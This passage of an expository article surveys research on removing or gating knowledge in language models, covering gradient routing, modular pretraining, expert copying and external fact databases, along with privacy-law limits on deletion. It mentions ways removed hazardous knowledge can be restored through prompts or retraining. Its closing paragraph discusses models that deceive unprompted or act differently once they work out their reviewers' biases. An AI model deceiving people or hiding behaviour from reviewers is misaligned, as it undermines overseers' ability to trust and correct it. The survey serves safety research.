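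*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a similar proposal for computer security, to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It suggests that companies let trusted researchers use restricted abilities, set finer tiers of access based on how likely and how serious misuse would be, and develop versions of general models limited to defensive tasks. Companies that host open-weight models for customers would also have to take part.

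A model can also learn to share knowledge with only some users. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2025) consider a company that wants its model to give confidential information to employees but not to the public. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to withhold particular knowledge when the prompt calls for it. The models withheld up to 95% of the targeted knowledge and kept 80% of their unrelated knowledge. The right answer appeared in the models' middle layers and remained until the last layer, where the decision to withhold it was made. Takashiro and colleagues describe this as pretending to forget.

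That is the right result for access control, because the employee still needs the answer. The method would be a poor way to remove anything from an open-weight model. Losing a fifth of unrelated knowledge is also hard to justify for a company that could instead keep its confidential files out of the model and check permissions before opening them.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a special marker that the provider's software places at the start of the model's reply. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is there and to refuse otherwise, even if a user types the marker into the prompt. The knowledge stays in the weights, so the protection depends on the provider's control of its own software. The paper recommends the method only as one layer among several.

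### Keeping facts outside the model

Another design stores facts outside the weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), a model learns to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The developer can then make it forget a fact by deleting the entry.

The paper tests this on TOFU, the data set of invented authors, with 5% of the data as the forget set. A statistical test compares the altered model with one that never saw the forget set. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting because the test found no clear difference between the two, though it could have missed a small one. Deleting entries passed the test without making the model less useful. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a newer version of the design, also passed. When the researchers stopped that model from using its database, its factual precision dropped substantially,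 which suggests that many of the facts were stored outside the weights.

To test what such deletions miss, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, made 12,228 of them across thirteen databases. They separated what the weights still held from what the model could retrieve through other entries. The residual ranged from 0.7% on the original model's database to 13.6% on the most difficult one they built. Unlike in most unlearning experiments, the wording of the question made no independent difference. They conclude that what the system forgets depends more on the database's administrator than on the model.

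A provider could use the same design for access control by connecting a hazardous database only for trusted users. But the tests on TOFU measured deletion, not access control, and they used facts about people, which fit easily into separate entries. A laboratory procedure or a programming skill would be harder to divide up. Deleting an entry also doesn't stop a user from deducing it from the remaining entries.

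### Confining knowledge to a removable part

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so knowledge of a dangerous subject ends up spread throughout the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where the model learns it. In simplified form, each weight changes according to

new weight = old weight − λ · m(x) · g(x)

where λ is the step size, g(x) is the gradient on example x, and m(x) is 1 if that example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. A developer can direct everything about virology to one region of the network and delete that region after training.

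The method can also work on text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters so that what it learned from predicting the word "California" went into a single dimension of its internal activity. The words most closely associated with that dimension then also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption. Once a region contains features that help to predict a subject, the model also uses them on related text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the subject. This would be an advantage over filtering, because the whole model learns from any passage that a filter misses.

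Their virology test was less impressive. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by only 1.69 on virology text, so the deletion badly damaged the model in general. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

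Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained the model on text that was half biology until it reached the level of a model trained on everything. This took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. A model trained without the biology articles took 85 million, and one also trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 92 million. Their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

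They also calculated how much knowledge leaks from unlabelled text into the part of the model that stays:

leakage = equivalent tokens / unlabelled tokens

Equivalent tokens are the number an ordinary model would need to see to learn as much. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled tokens the model actually saw. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted its Spanish region, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English, and a dangerous part of chemistry may be harder to separate from the rest. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could restore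 the missing knowledge through the prompt, as with filtering.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several groups of users. Each layer of their model has a core and a few small modules, and its output is

output = core(h) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

where h is the layer's input and mᵢ is 1 if the user may use module i and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations from a single training run. With filtering, every combination needs its own run, and just the five that the researchers compared took five times as much computation.

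Much like Rathi and Radford, they measure removal by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a ratio of 1 means the removal had no effect. When only half the training data was labeled, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

That is a clear improvement, but a model with the equivalent of 60% of an ordinary model's training is far from ignorant. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models predict specialist text largely from general knowledge of language. In a separate experiment with full labels, the ratio fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it stayed close to the ratio for filtering. Their training method also lets specialist text change the core some of the time (half the time in the 800-million-parameter model), so the separation is incomplete by design. They tried to restore the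 knowledge with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the modules.

All these methods have to be in place when the model first learns the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move knowledge around in a finished model. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For each expert i, they calculate

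Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where f is how often the router picks that expert on each kind of text. They copy the experts with the highest Δ and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts. Finally, they delete the copies and use a light version of RMU to clean up what is left.

On a 35-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the biology quiz WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and changed the general-knowledge score by less than 3 points. Further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the quiz score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best of the other unlearning methods, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

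These figures don't show what someone who downloads the published model could do with it. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so the experts can absorb some of the knowledge that returns. Someone with only the published model doesn't have those experts, and could also train it directly on the missing subject, which is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning.

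*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes how a provider could switch on private experts for authorised users. The permission comes from a separate identity system, so nothing in the prompt can change it, and the experts stay off if the permission is missing or malformed. The paper states that this confines only newly trained knowledge and doesn't erase what the public part already contains. Locking a module achieves little if the rest of the model contains the same knowledge, so access control by module depends on removal. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

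### When a personal fact can be inferred

Requests to erase personal data seem the easiest case for removal, and Barez and colleagues consider them the most viable use of unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, with exceptions such as some uses in the public interest. According to Bogen and colleagues, it is unsettled how this right applies to a trained model, as opposed to its training data. They think it would be an extreme reading of the right to require deleting a whole model at one person's request. Deadlines add to the difficulty, because California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, and retraining a large model for each request would be prohibitively expensive.

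Whether retraining a model is enough depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used their records without consent may be satisfied if it retrains the model without those records, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that people properly agreed to share. Someone who objects to what the model reveals needs more than retraining, because the model may still be able to infer the same information.

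Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has none of a person's records but has learned from the records of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and a few demographic details and asks about their health. The model combines these details with what it has learned and produces a sensitive answer, which may violate the person's privacy even if the answer is wrong.

Removal does so little here because an illness, unlike a telephone number, can often be guessed. If 90% of similar people have it, a model that was not trained on the person's records can still give the right answer a probability of 0.9, so the records would add only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, of information.

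California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone. Bogen and colleagues distinguish inferences a system has stored from those it could make. A company can delete a stored guess about somebody's health, and the law may well expect it to. If the model would make the guess only when asked, there is no record to delete, and Bogen and colleagues think suppressing the answer is more appropriate. To suppress it, the company may have to keep the information the person wants it to forget, as with other filters.

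European law has a precedent for suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from search results for a person's name, but only on its versions for EU member states. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in those countries from reaching the links through those searches. It did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. The case was about a search engine, so it doesn't settle what a court would require of a language model. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while tests of a model can only give probabilities.

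### Matching the approach to the knowledge

The table compares the main kinds of knowledge that people ask developers to remove. The costs are rough estimates, and nobody knows the lower end well for hazardous detail.

| Kind of knowledge | Recoverable from | By whom | Cost of recovery | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary personal data, such as a telephone number | Another copy | Anyone who can look it up | About 33 bits for ten random digits | Removal |
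| Predictable personal data, such as a common illness | A description of the person and patterns in other people's data | Anyone who knows a little about the person | Often less than 1 bit | Control of outputs |
| Copied text | Surviving copies and quotations | Anyone who has the text | Close to the length of the text | Removal of copies, plus a filter for close matches |
| Hazardous detail | A description, the remaining science, or retraining | Experts, and anyone who downloads a model they have retrained | From a page in the prompt to hundreds of millions of training tokens | Removal for open-weight models, access by user for private ones |
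| General scientific concepts | A definition, a textbook, or deduction | Almost anyone | A sentence to a few chapters | Control of use |
| Dispositions, such as deceptiveness | Ordinary skills and almost any kind of text | Possibly the model itself, with no user asking | Unknown, possibly very low | Training and monitoring of behaviour |

Copied text is easier to remove than the characters and styles in it. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's photographs from places such as Disney World. Preventing that might mean removing other cartoon mice too. Copyright law also permits some copying, for example in parody, so even perfect removal would block lawful uses. Whether a drawing infringes can depend on what somebody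 does with it, which favours controlling how the knowledge is used over removing it.

A developer can handle hazardous detail differently in different releases. If it trains a model to keep that detail in a removable module, it could offer the full model to verified researchers through its own service and publish the weights without the module. It would need strong evidence that the published weights lack the knowledge, since it couldn't take them back.

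Neither approach suits dispositions well. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them. Soares's argument about deception supports the same conclusion, and checking users' identities wouldn't help if a model deceives people without being asked to. Barez and colleagues suggest using unlearning more narrowly, to remove what a model knows about its own situation, such as the known biases of the people who review its answers. Developers could then see whether it behaves differently. But the model might work out much of its situation again from its prompts.
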